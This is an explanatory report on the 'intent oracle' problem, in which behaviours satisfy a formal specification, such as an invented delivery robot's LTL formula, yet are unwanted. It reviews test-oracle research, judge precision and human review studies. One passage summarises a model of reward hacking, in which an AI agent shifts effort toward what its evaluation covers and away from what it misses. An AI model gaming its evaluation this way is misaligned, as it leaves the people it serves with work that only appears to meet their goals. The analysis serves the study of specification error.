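# The intent oracle problem: judging which specification-satisfying behaviors are unwanted

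## What a search can find and what it cannot decide

The intent oracle problem is deciding which behaviors a system's designer would reject among those that satisfy the designer's formal specification. It comes up wherever a program searches for behavior on somebody's behalf, such as in robot planning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A behavior, or trace, is one complete run of the system, recorded as a sequence of states. A formal specification is a statement in a logical language that any given behavior either satisfies or violates, so a planner can search for a satisfying behavior and prove that it has found one. But people leave things out when they write specifications, so a behavior can satisfy every clause and still be unwanted. The word "oracle" comes from software testing, where it means a way of determining whether a result is right or wrong.

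### Five ways to satisfy one formula

Many specifications for robots use linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about how things unfold over time. Its smallest parts are atomic propositions, statements such as "the robot is in the lab" that are true or false at each moment. Two of its main operators are F and G. F p, read "eventually p", holds for a run if p is true at some point in it. G p, read "always p", holds if p is true at every point. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) describe F as reachability and G as safety in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*.

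Take an invented case, a delivery robot in an office with this specification:

F delivered ∧ G ¬red

∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The proposition "delivered" is true once the parcel is on the desk, and "red" is true whenever the robot is inside a zone marked red on the floor. So the parcel must eventually reach the desk, and the robot must never enter the red zone. The formula has a common form. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) uses it as one of its two test families, with a goal in place of the desk and bomb cells in place of the red zone.

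| Behavior | What the robot does | The author's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A | Drives round the zone and sets the parcel down on the desk | Wanted |
| B | Throws the parcel onto the desk | Unwanted |
| C | Pushes a trolley into the red zone to clear its path | Unwanted |
| D | Delivers, then parks across the emergency exit | Unwanted |
| E | Delivers two hours late | Disputed |

All five satisfy the formula. The throw in B ends with the parcel on the desk. In C the trolley enters the red zone but the robot doesn't, and "red" is a proposition about the robot. In D the trouble starts after the delivery, when the formula requires only that the robot stay out of the zone. E satisfies it because the operators of LTL put events in order but set no durations in seconds, as Quartey (2026) points out in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*. Signal temporal logic attaches a time interval to each operator, so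 an author can require delivery within thirty minutes. Whether this author ever had a deadline in mind is a separate question, and a later section discusses whether there is always a fact about what the author intended.

### The specification set and the intent set

Write S for the specification set, the set of all behaviors that satisfy the formula. This is a standard way to think of a specification; *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) defines one as exactly such a set of trajectories. Write I for the intent set, the behaviors that the author would accept, whether or not the author could write them down. An authoring error is any mismatch between S and I, and a mismatch can run in two directions:

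- S \ I contains the behaviors that satisfy the specification and that the author would reject. These are the unwanted satisfying behaviors. B, C and D belong here.
- I \ S contains the behaviors that the author would accept and that violate the specification. Suppose the robot meets the recipient in the corridor and hands over the parcel. The parcel never reaches the desk, so F delivered fails, and the author is perfectly happy.

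An error of the corridor kind leaves the author with one fewer option. An error of the throwing kind is worse, because the search returns the behavior with a proof of correctness. What follows is mostly about this second kind.

Work on software testing already distinguishes I from S, but in different terms. In *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011) use "specification" to mean a program's true requirements, an abstract and perfect notion of correctness, and warn that written requirements, formal or not, may well differ from these. Their "specification" is I in this report's notation, and the formula that defines S is one of the written texts that may be flawed.

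Even a formula with two propositions can fail to match what its author meant. Quartey gives the example of a robot that must visit the kitchen and the fridge, with the formula F(kitchen ∧ F fridge). A reader will probably take this to mean "first the kitchen, then the fridge". The formula requires a fridge visit at the same time as some kitchen visit or later. But it also allows the robot to visit the fridge beforehand, and it allows one moment to count as both visits if the two propositions can be true together. If the author meant a strict order, the formula contains an authoring error.

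### Why the search sees only one of the sets

A typical search works on graphs. In the version that Tumova and colleagues describe, the solver translates the formula into an automaton, a small machine that reads a run step by step and tracks how much of the formula the run has fulfilled. The solver combines the automaton with a model of the robot's possible moves and searches the combined graph for a path that leads to a cycle through an accepting state. Such a path translates back into a plan that satisfies the formula. If no such path exists, no plan within the model satisfies it. A reinforcement learner can train on the same kind of combination, with the automaton's state added to its own. After finding a plan, the solver can rule it out and search for another, so in principle it can keep listing members of S.

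A solver needs only the propositions to check a formula. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (2025) defines a trajectory as satisfying an LTL formula if the sequence of labels it produces does, where a label is the list of propositions true at a given moment. In each of the five deliveries, neither proposition is true at first, and then "delivered" becomes true and stays true. Tumova and colleagues record a new label only when a proposition changes value, so under their method A to E all produce the same sequence. Any procedure that works from the sequence alone must therefore give all five the same verdict. Quartey notes more generally that physically different scenes can share one symbolic description. The abstraction is useful, Quartey adds, as long as the omitted differences don't invalidate the reasoning, but they do when the task is to tell A from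 B.

Storing more than the labels, such as the parcel's speed, the trolley's position and the floor plan with its exits, would not by itself let the solver decide which behaviors are unwanted. Suppose two authors have identical robots and identical offices. One sends cushions and doesn't mind if the robot throws them, while the other sends glassware. Both write F delivered ∧ G ¬red. B is in I for the first author but not for the second. The search receives the same formula and model from both, so it returns the same behaviors to both, however detailed the model is.

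The second author can add a clause that forbids throwing, but only after somebody has thought of throwing. The same argument then applies to the longer formula, since two authors may agree on every clause of it and still disagree about the emergency exit. The revisions would end only with a formula for which S and I coincide, and the search cannot recognize that formula if it is given one.

Tumova and colleagues write that LTL "distinguishes the desired robot behaviors from the unwanted ones". This is a fair description of what authors use the logic for, but it is true of a particular formula only if S equals I. Quartey more carefully treats a plan that is "correct by construction" as correct relative to its specification, to the link between its symbols and the physical world, and to its model of the robot's actions. Whether the specification expresses the user's intent is a separate question.

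Something other than the search has to decide whether a satisfying behavior is wanted. This role is called the intent oracle, and a judge is anything concrete and fallible that fills it. The four main candidates are people who look at the behaviors, a second formal specification written separately from the first, a classifier trained on behaviors labelled wanted or unwanted, and a general language model prompted for a verdict. The next section examines the claim that using any of these only moves the author's error into the judge.

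### The older problem in software testing

Software testers have faced a version of this difficulty for decades. Testing a program means running it on some input and checking whether the result is right, and researchers have studied how to choose inputs more than how to check results. Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, observed that much of the testing literature assumed an oracle was available, and that "in many cases such an oracle is pragmatically unattainable". Taromirad and Runeson (2023), in *A Literature Survey of Assertions in Software Testing*, quote that line at the start of their account of the problem. Weyuker's clearest cases were programs that people write to find an answer they don't already know, which leaves the tester with no correct output to compare against.

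In the standard survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015), Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a function that accepts or rejects a sequence of testing activity. The function may be partial, so it might give no verdict on some runs. They also define a "ground truth" oracle, which always gives the correct verdict. They say nobody can know this oracle except in the most trivial cases, but they use it to define what fallible oracles approximate. A perfect intent oracle would be a ground truth oracle, and judges correspond to ordinary test oracles.

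Barr and colleagues sort the literature from 1978 to 2012 (694 publications) into four classes. The delivery robot example shows how much each class can contribute once a behavior has satisfied the formula.

Specified oracles (317 publications) check a system against a formal specification. If the specification is F delivered ∧ G ¬red, such an oracle passes all five behaviors, including B, C and D, so it doesn't help here unless someone writes a different specification.

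Derived oracles (245) base their verdict on other material, such as documentation, earlier versions of the system or an independently written program that ought to give the same output. Logs from last year's robot might serve as such material. If that robot always set its parcels down, a throw would stand out. This comparison assumes that the previous version was right, an assumption Barr and colleagues identify in the practice of retesting software after a change. If last year's robot also parked across the exit, D would look normal.

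Implicit oracles (76) rely on knowledge that holds for nearly every program, such as that a crash is an error. They need no specification or domain knowledge. Such an oracle would catch a robot that tips over on the way, but it would probably pass D. Even this knowledge has exceptions, since a crash can be the desired result in a system designed to find crashes.

In the remaining class (56), no automatic oracle is available, so a human tester has to check the results. Most research in this class tries to reduce that work by giving the tester fewer, shorter or more readable cases.

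The counts give only a rough idea of where researchers put their effort, because each class had its own list of search terms and the list for formal specifications was long. The four candidates for judge fit the classes unevenly. People and second specifications fit clearly. A trained classifier is a derived oracle, and Barr and colleagues already cite several. A general language model has no counterpart in the survey, whose literature ends in 2012. The closest class is perhaps the implicit oracle, since it also applies general knowledge to an unfamiliar system.

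Testers usually have an oracle problem because they have no specification. Patel and Hierons (2018) excluded specification-based testing from *A mapping study on testing non-testable systems* because they understand the oracle problem to imply that no specification is available. The robot's author, by contrast, has a specification, F delivered ∧ G ¬red, and a proof that the robot meets it, but still doesn't know whether to deploy the robot.

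Software testers have met the same problem. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Kaner describes a program that correctly adds 2 and 2 to get 4 but takes ten hours to do it. This is behavior E in another setting. A tester can add a time limit, but Kaner, following the tester Doug Hoffman, then asks whether the test also covers the contents of the computer's memory, the files on its disk, and whatever the program may have sent to the printer. Hoffman argues that nobody can fully specify the state in which a system should end up, because too many variables might matter. The trolley and the emergency exit are two of those variables.

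### Misses, false alarms and base rates

A fallible judge can miss an unwanted behavior by passing it, or raise a false alarm by flagging a wanted one. Kaner uses the same terms, "miss" and "false alarm", for test oracles. Staats and colleagues call an oracle "sound" if it never passes a wrong result and "complete" if it never rejects a right one. They consider sound oracles rare in practice because an oracle typically observes only part of a program's output and state and can't detect faults in the rest. Their example of a false alarm is an oracle that expects exactly 1⅓ and rejects 1.3334 in an application where 1.3334 is acceptable.

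Either property is trivial to obtain alone. A judge that passes everything has no false alarms, and a judge that flags everything has no misses. So a useful report on a judge needs at least two numbers. Recall is the share of unwanted behaviors that the judge flags. Precision is the share of flagged behaviors that really are unwanted. If J is the set of flagged behaviors and U the set of unwanted ones in some finite batch drawn from S, then

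recall = |J ∩ U| / |U| and precision = |J ∩ U| / |J|.

A third number, the false-alarm rate, is the share of wanted behaviors that the judge flags. A judge with a low false-alarm rate can still have very low precision, though people often confuse a low false-alarm rate with high precision.

Suppose a solver produces 1,000 behaviors that satisfy the specification, 20 of which are unwanted, and a judge has a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. The judge flags 18 of the 20 unwanted behaviors, but it also flags 49 of the 980 wanted ones.

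| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Wanted | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The judge flags 67 behaviors and 18 of them are unwanted, a precision of about 27%. Nearly three flags in four are false alarms. The cause is the base rate, the share of unwanted behaviors in the batch: wanted behaviors outnumber unwanted ones by 49 to 1, so a small error rate on the large group outweighs a high success rate on the small one. In general, with base rate b, recall r and false-alarm rate f,

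precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

Precision in this batch would reach 50% if the judge's false-alarm rate fell from 5% to about 1.8% and its recall stayed the same.

The judge can still be useful. Of all the behaviors, 2% were unwanted, but among the 933 that it passes, only about 0.2% are. If the solver can replace a discarded plan in a second, the 49 false alarms hardly matter. If each flag stops a robot in a corridor and calls a person to look, that many false alarms may lead the person to stop looking. Overall accuracy is of little help in evaluating the judge, because it classifies about 949 of the 1,000 behaviors correctly, while a judge that passes everything classifies about 980 correctly.

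The base rate depends on how the search picks its plans. Tumova and colleagues describe searches that must satisfy the formula and also minimize time or energy. If throwing a parcel is quicker than setting it down, a search for the fastest plan will choose B over A, and the batch may contain far more than 2% unwanted behaviors. The same judge would have a precision of about 95% if 500 of 1,000 behaviors were unwanted, but only about 3.5% if 2 were. Precision measured on a test set where half the behaviors are unwanted is therefore a poor guide to precision on a batch where few are.

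All of these figures also depend on somebody knowing which 20 behaviors are unwanted. An invented example can stipulate this, but in a real evaluation somebody has to label the batch and put E in one row or the other. Barr and colleagues remark that one could, "from a purely philosophical point of view", treat human oracles as correct, though this makes correctness a subjective assessment. In practice, measured recall is a rate of agreement with whoever did the labelling. If the labellers overlooked the emergency exit, as the author did, a judge that also overlooks it will score no worse.

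## The claim that every judge only moves the error

Suppose the author of the delivery specification adds a judge to catch the throw, the trolley and the blocked exit. The judge has to give verdicts on behaviors that nobody has looked at yet, so something must fix those verdicts in advance, whether a rule, a set of labels, a prompt or a reviewer's instructions. Whatever it is, it is finite, somebody wrote it, and it defines the set A of behaviors that the judge would accept.

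The relocation claim is that a judge only moves authoring error from the formula to the judge. The author wanted I but wrote a formula that defines S, and the two didn't match. Whoever set up the judge also tried to specify I and arrived at A, and nothing guarantees that A matches I either. A further judge could check A, but it would have its own author and finite instructions, as would every judge after it.

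People who prove programs correct for a living often make a similar claim. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an article by Galois, a company that does this work for clients, concludes that "no tool can remove the burden of clarifying our ideas". In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects that once AI makes proofs easy to produce, the difficulty will move to defining the specification correctly.

The claim can mean at least three things, and they need different evidence:

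- The logical reading: no judge comes with a guarantee of matching the intent.
- The quantitative reading: the error that remains after judging is no smaller than the error before it.
- The qualitative reading: the error now sits somewhere harder to see.

### Why no procedure can certify a match

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, gives the main reason to accept the logical reading. One can define mechanically what it means for a program to meet a formal specification, because both are formal objects. The user's intent is not formal, and it reaches the checker as informal language, if at all. Lahiri argues that no algorithm can therefore ensure that a specification is faithful to what its user meant.

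*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request for a program that removes duplicates from a list. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user wants 1, 2, 3, 4, which keeps one copy of each number. Another wants 1, 3, 4, which drops every number that repeats. Both type the same request, so a procedure that uses only their words will fail at least one of them. Lahiri concludes that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user".

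The logical reading is true of any judge that works from a finite text. Barr and colleagues make a similar point about test oracles, which in general can't be both sound and complete. An author who judges in person is a partial exception, because the author has the intent and needs no text to convey it. But somebody still decides what the author sees, and if the camera points at the desk, the author won't see the exit.

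Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, put the point in its most ambitious form. They model an AI agent that divides a limited budget of effort among several qualities of its work, only some of which the evaluation covers. Let w be the weight that the designer gives a quality, r the weight that the evaluation gives it, and λ, between 0 and 1, the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent. The agent then acts as if the quality had this weight:

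- λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it,
- (1 − λ)w if the evaluation doesn't.

An uncovered quality gets only a fraction 1 − λ of its proper weight, while every covered quality gets a larger fraction. So the agent shifts effort away from uncovered qualities and does worse than it could have on the same budget. Wang and Huang intend this argument to apply to reward models, human ratings, rule-based checks and any mixture of them.

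But the proof assumes that the evaluation leaves some quality uncovered, which is most of what the relocation claim needs to establish. It also compares the outcome with an ideal rather than with the outcome under a worse evaluation. Wang and Huang's extension of the argument to agents with many tools relies on the distortion growing as coverage falls, which implies that better coverage reduces it. Their result supports the claim that some error remains, but gives no reason to think that as much remains as before.

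### How much error is left

In the earlier batch of 1,000 satisfying behaviors, 20 were unwanted. A judge that misses a quarter of the unwanted behaviors would flag 15 and pass 5. Nobody can guarantee anything about this judge, and its set A doesn't match I, but it still removes three-quarters of the unwanted behaviors, so the quantitative reading of the claim doesn't follow from the logical one.

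Now suppose that all 20 unwanted behaviors block an emergency exit, and that neither the author nor the person who set up the judge thought about exits. The judge passes all 20, even if it catches three-quarters of the unwanted behaviors in other batches. Between these two cases, the number of unwanted behaviors left depends on how much the judge's misses overlap with the author's.

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, as before, the batch comes out like this:

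| | Unwanted behaviors that pass | Wanted behaviors that pass | Unwanted share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 20 | 980 | 2.0% |
| Judge misses a quarter | 5 | 931 | 0.5% |
| Judge shares the author's blind spot | 20 | 931 | 2.1% |

The last row is slightly worse than having no judge, because the judge discarded 49 good deliveries and no bad ones. Still, a judge that only discards behaviors can't add an unwanted one to a fixed batch. The behaviors that pass both the formula and the judge form the set S ∩ A, and the unwanted ones among them, (S ∩ A) \ I, were all in S \ I already, so their number can only fall or stay the same. The errors a judge adds are false alarms, which are new errors rather than existing ones that have moved.

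This reassurance applies only if the batch stays fixed, and a solver that replaces every discarded plan changes the batch. An author who trusts the judge may also write the formula less carefully, which would make S itself worse.

The figure of a quarter is invented, but measured figures come close to it. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had language models translate programming competition problems into formal specifications, then ran each specification on test cases with known answers. Competitors had designed many of these cases to break one another's programs. The tests exposed errors in 191 otherwise working specifications by OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. When the researchers asked the same model to judge these specifications, it accepted 49 of them as correct, or 25.7%.

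A model that reviews its own work should be the judge most likely to share its author's blind spots, yet this one flagged 142 of its 191 faulty specifications (74%). That is strong evidence against the quantitative reading as a general claim. However, the 191 include only specifications whose errors the tests exposed. Errors that both the tests and the model missed aren't counted, so the model's true detection rate may be lower than 74%.

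*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) also measured false alarms. Part of its benchmark pairs English requirements with contracts in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A contract formally specifies what a piece of code needs and what it guarantees. In 182 of the pairs, the contract doesn't match the requirement but still passes the verifier, since passing was a condition for inclusion in the benchmark they came from. Without a judge, all 182 errors remain. A language model given the requirement and the contract in one prompt caught most of them, but it missed a quarter of the pairs in which an edit to the English text had caused the mismatch, and it disputed 20% of the faithful contracts.

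In both studies the judge compares a whole specification with an English description, so the rates don't apply to a judge that watches robots. But the studies still show that an imperfect judge, written by fallible people, can remove a large share of the error.

Lahiri accepts the logical reading but rejects the quantitative one. The 2026 article recommends asking the user questions where the answers will settle the most. TiCoder, a system Lahiri helped build, generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of correct verdicts on AI-written code rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder. The direction of the effect is clear enough, though the study was small and used benchmark problems.

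### Whether the error gets harder to see

The formula F delivered ∧ G ¬red fits on one line, and a colleague might notice within a minute that it doesn't mention exits. Nobody could find the same omission by reading the millions of numbers inside a trained classifier. The qualitative reading looks right for the classifier but wrong for Kleppmann's case. Kleppmann mainly has labor in mind. The proof for the seL4 operating-system kernel, which has 8,700 lines of code, took 20 person-years, and writing a specification is far quicker. But a proof may also make errors easier to find, because it limits them to the specification and its link to the world, which is much less to search than all of the code.

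*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) has evidence on both sides. It audits CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming problems that uses a second specification as its judge. A person wrote a reference specification for each problem, and a model's own specification counts as correct only if the model can prove it equivalent to the reference. The audit found arguably erroneous references in 80 of the problems, and CLEVER's creators reviewed each finding and accepted them all. Earlier work that tested the specifications automatically had flagged only 18.

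However, the faults were found because there were two specifications to compare. Three AI systems wrote their own specifications and tried to prove them equivalent to the references. When a proof failed, the system had to argue which specification was wrong. In the first run, the system built on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 59 problems, blamed the reference alone on 66 and blamed its own specification alone on 9. On 22 more, it judged that the two specifications expressed different but defensible readings of the problem. Comparing a faulty specification with an independent one turns a hidden fault into a disagreement that somebody can investigate, unless both are wrong in the same way. Sosso and colleagues point to an extreme case in which nothing can satisfy either specification. The two are then trivially equivalent, so the benchmark would accept the match.

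Lahiri had found the same pattern on a smaller scale. Human reviewers had labelled a set of Dafny specifications as wrong, weak or strong. One "strong" specification was for a program that finds the elements two arrays share. It required every element of the result to be in both arrays and forbade repeats, but an empty result also satisfies those conditions. Lahiri altered the known outputs of test cases and measured how many of the altered outputs each specification rejected. This one accepted a result that left out a shared element, and scored only 0.6. At least two more "strong" specifications were also too weak.

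In three other cases a specification seemed to reject a correct output, but the tests were wrong. For example, somebody had copied the cube of 5 as 25 instead of 125. The tests had exposed mistakes by the human reviewers, but they were also a judge with authoring errors of their own, which the specifications exposed. Lahiri's tool could check only 64 of the 153 specifications, so these counts are probably too low.

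Evidence from language-model critics better supports the qualitative reading. Amster and colleagues compared two ways of prompting a judge of theorem statements in Lean, a language for formal mathematics. In the first, a model saw the English requirement and the formal statement together, with a list of harmless differences to ignore. In the second, one model translated the formal statement back into English without seeing the requirement, and another model compared the two English texts. The two-step method raised the average of the judge's success rates on faithful and unfaithful statements from 83.2% to 87.9%, but only because false alarms fell from about 30% to about 13%. Recall, the share of unfaithful statements the judge caught, fell from 95.9% to 88.4%, so misses nearly tripled, which the average alone doesn't show.

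### What each judge requires someone to author

| Judge | What someone must author | Who authors it | How a mistake there would come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who look at behaviors | Instructions, the question they answer, and the recording they see | The organizer of the review; each reviewer adds unwritten standards | Reviewers disagree, or one asks something that the instructions don't cover |
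| Second specification | Another formula and the definitions of its propositions | Preferably someone who hasn't read the first formula | The two formulas give different verdicts on a behavior, and somebody looks into it |
| Learned classifier | Example behaviors, their labels, and the choice of what to record about each | Engineers who collect the examples and people who label them | Somebody checks its verdicts on new behaviors by hand |
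| Language-model critic | A prompt that describes the task, and the choice of what to show the model | The writer of the prompt; the model's developer shapes the rest | Somebody runs it on behaviors whose verdicts are already known, and counts misses and false alarms separately |

In each row, people discover a mistake only if two sources conflict and somebody can say which is right. If neither the author nor the judge has considered exits, they agree on every run that ends in front of one, and nobody investigates. So how much error remains depends first on whether the judge misses what the author missed.

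It also depends on what happens when a solver keeps searching until the judge passes a plan. The solver discards every plan the judge flags, so the one it stops at may be a throw that the judge failed to recognize.

The claim also depends on whether the intent is settled. Galois describes asking clients whether a specification should allow some behavior and hearing that they haven't thought about that situation. If the delivery robot's author has no view on a parcel that arrives two hours late, then a judge that flags it is neither right nor wrong, and behavior E doesn't belong in a count of errors.

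## The case for people judging behaviors

The person who wrote F delivered ∧ G ¬red didn't consider that the parcel could be thrown, but could judge a video of it flying across the office in a few seconds. The main argument for using people as judges is that they can reject a throw when they see it, without having to imagine it in advance and express it correctly in logic, as they would to exclude it with a formula.

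There is good evidence that people find specifications hard to write. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2023) studied over two years how students and researchers understand LTL. They looked at how people translate between English and formulas, and how well they relate formulas to particular traces. Translating English into formulas caused the most errors, and researchers in formal methods and robotics made errors similar to the students'.

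*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues) bases the argument on the psychological claim that people generally find it easier to recognize something than to generate it. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) applies the argument to a robot that should deliver each object before it picks up the next. The paper's imagined user can't write this rule in temporal logic but can say whether any given run is acceptable.

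The human judge can also be the author, who knows the intent without needing it written down. Much of this advantage disappears when the reviewer is someone else and has to work from the author's instructions.

### Reading a formula is a different task

In two experiments at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, people did badly at checking temporal specifications, but they were judging formulas, so the results don't show that people are bad at judging behaviors. Checking a formula means deciding whether every behavior that satisfies it is wanted (whether S is a subset of I), which is harder than deciding whether one behavior belongs to I. S usually has infinitely many members, and a reader who wants to reject the formula must first think of an unwanted one.

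In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) taught 62 people the rules of capture the flag on a grid. They then gave each person 30 starting positions, each with a specification in signal temporal logic that constrained the blue team's moves. For each one, participants had to say whether every plan that met the specification would win, some such plan could lose, or no plan could meet the specification. Their average accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. For half of the specifications in the pool, every plan that met the specification would win, so someone who always gave that answer would have scored about 50%.

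Participants mostly erred by accepting specifications that were invalid. They were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. They would then have missed the unwanted behaviors that also satisfied the specification, which are the ones that matter here.

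Some questions presented the specification in English or as a decision tree, but neither format made a significant difference, so the symbols don't seem to have been the main obstacle. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but the 13 participants who had it were about as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues searched a decade of research and found 25 papers that claimed people could interpret temporal-logic specifications, none of which had tested the claim on anyone.

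In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help people read specifications better by having them work through examples. Their 55 participants played a simpler game, in which a single agent had to reach a goal within 30 steps while keeping its distance from stationary opponents. Each participant judged ten specifications as valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50% on average.

A control group only read the specifications. Two other groups had to steer the agent through the game and submit the routes as evidence. They needed three winning routes that satisfied the specification to answer "valid", or one losing route that satisfied it to answer "invalid". In one of these groups, a program rejected any route that broke the specification.

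| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Submitted routes, unchecked | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Submitted routes, checked by a program | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%, and the groups didn't differ significantly. The extra work roughly doubled the time without a detectable gain, but each group had fewer than 20 people, too few to rule out a small gain.

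This time, participants did not do significantly worse on invalid specifications than on valid ones. The submitted routes suggest how some of the errors arose. In the unchecked group, 34% of the routes broke the specification. Right answers were more likely than wrong ones to come with routes that satisfied the specification when it was valid, but less likely when it was invalid. It seems that people understood the rules well enough to find three legal, winning routes and concluded that the specification was safe, when a legal, losing route also existed. Hurley and colleagues think that producing examples may have drawn attention to a small part of what the specification allowed.

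Every participant knew what a loss looked like, because the rules of the game defined it, but they had difficulty thinking of a legal route to one. One participant got around this by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. Finding such routes is a search problem, which solvers are good at. Hurley and colleagues suggest letting a machine find these edge cases, such as runs that only just satisfy the specification, and show them to people.

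Both experiments are strong evidence against showing the author a formula and asking whether it looks right, but much weaker evidence against showing the author a behavior. Weak evidence suggests that people judge single traces more accurately. Siu and colleagues reanalyzed the part of Greenman and colleagues' data in which people decided whether a trace satisfied a formula, and found higher accuracy than in their own experiment. However, Greenman and colleagues' participants already knew some temporal logic and chose between two answers instead of three. They were also judging whether the trace satisfied a formula, not whether anyone would want that behavior.

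### How PICK turns verdicts into a formula

Prasad and colleagues built a tool called PICK that lets people choose a formula without reading any. The user describes the requirement in English, and a language model proposes several candidate formulas, usually about four. The user then judges concrete examples on which the candidates disagree. For LTL, where the examples are traces, it works like this:

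1. PICK groups together candidates that are satisfied by exactly the same traces.
2. It looks for traces that one candidate accepts and another rejects. Software can do this for any two LTL formulas that aren't equivalent.
3. The user sees two traces at a time and accepts or rejects each, or marks it as unsure.
4. If the user accepts a trace, every candidate that accepts it gets an upvote and every candidate that rejects it gets a downvote. If the user rejects a trace, every candidate that accepts it gets a downvote, and the others get nothing.
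5. A candidate with two downvotes drops out. The process ends when only one candidate is left and it has at least one upvote, or when none is left.

A rejection adds no upvotes, since a candidate shouldn't win merely because the user disliked the alternatives. PICK shows traces in pairs because people notice differences more easily when two similar cases are side by side.

Suppose the author of the delivery specification types "deliver the parcel and keep out of the red zone", and the language model proposes three candidates:

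- P: F delivered ∧ G ¬red. The robot delivers and never enters the zone.
- Q: ¬red U delivered. U means "until", so the robot must deliver and must stay out of the zone until then, but may enter it afterwards.
- R: F delivered. The robot delivers and may go anywhere.

A session could then go as follows.

| Trace | Author's verdict | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers, then drives home through the zone | Reject | no change | 1 downvote | 1 downvote |
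| Cuts through the zone, then delivers | Reject | no change | no change | 2 downvotes, out |
| Delivers and never enters the zone | Accept | 1 upvote | 1 upvote | already out |
| Delivers, then enters the zone twice | Reject | no change | 2 downvotes, out | already out |

Four verdicts are enough to select P, and the author never had to know what U means. If every candidate is eliminated instead, the user may have misjudged a trace, the language model may not have proposed a correct formula, or the user's wishes may be inconsistent. A later section discusses the last possibility.

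But none of these traces shows a throw. PICK builds its traces from the propositions in the candidates, which here are "delivered" and "red", so throwing the parcel and setting it down on the desk produce the same trace. The author would choose P, the formula that caused the problem. PICK can correct a formula that combines its propositions wrongly, but it can't reveal a missing proposition unless one of the candidates includes it. Its studies are still useful as evidence of how well people judge concrete cases.

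### What people got right and wrong

Before LTL, Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on regular expressions, which are patterns that define a set of acceptable strings, such as valid dates, and on access-control policies, which define who may view or edit what. They recruited three groups of 50 crowd workers with programming experience. One group read a list of candidates and chose one, or answered that none was correct. The other two groups judged examples, one with the list visible and one without it.

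| Problem | Read and chose | Judged examples, list visible | Judged examples, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strings of a's and b's | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates (no correct candidate) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Access to accounts | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Access to a gradebook | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Access to servers | 46% | 60% | 64% |

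People who judged examples did better on all seven problems, though the difference wasn't significant for variable names and access to servers. This is the most direct evidence for the defenders' argument, because all three groups had the same descriptions and the same underlying candidates. Experience didn't make up for the lack of examples, since none of the 13 readers who said they used regular expressions regularly solved both the problem about a's and b's and the one about dates.

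The result for dates probably overstates how well participants judged the candidates. None of the candidates was correct, so the right outcome was to eliminate all of them. Careless voting also eliminates candidates, so some participants may have reached the right outcome by making mistakes.

The temporal-logic study is the closest to the delivery robot case. It had 50 participants, none of whom needed to know any LTL, and it used three descriptions of colored lights on an instrument panel. One description required the red light to be on in exactly one state. Prasad and colleagues took their candidate formulas from two earlier studies, including one by Greenman and colleagues, in which people trained in LTL had written formulas for the same descriptions. The new participants saw only traces, not the formulas.

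The novices arrived at the correct formula in 84 of 150 attempts (56.0%). In the two earlier studies, trained participants wrote a correct formula in 104 of 240 attempts (43.3%) and 59 of 134 attempts (44.0%). When each description was compared separately, the novices did significantly better only on the one with the red light on exactly once.

The comparison favors the novices in one respect, because they chose from a set that always contained a correct formula, while the trained participants had to write one from scratch. In a sense this is the defenders' point, since they claim that choosing is easier than writing. The novices also did much better than chance. The sets had three, seven and nine candidates, so picking at random would have succeeded about 20% of the time on average. But a language model may not propose a correct formula, and the study didn't test how novices would cope with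 that.

The novices also failed in 44% of their attempts, which sounds bad for a judge. However, a failed session doesn't mean that most of the verdicts in it were wrong. Under PICK's rules, every misjudged trace is a downvote for the correct formula, and two downvotes eliminate it. For the description with nine candidates, the participants who succeeded judged a median of 14 traces. If a person misjudges each trace with a probability of 0.1, independently of the others, then the probability of at least two mistakes in 14 traces is

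1 − 0.9¹⁴ − 14 × 0.1 × 0.9¹³ ≈ 0.42.

So people who judge nine traces in ten correctly could fail about as often as these participants did. This is a rough calculation, since participants could revise their verdicts and mistakes probably cluster on the harder traces. If a single downvote eliminated a candidate, the same person would fail 77% of the time. Prasad and colleagues started with that rule, and many pilot participants eliminated every candidate. This happened noticeably less often after they raised the threshold to two downvotes.

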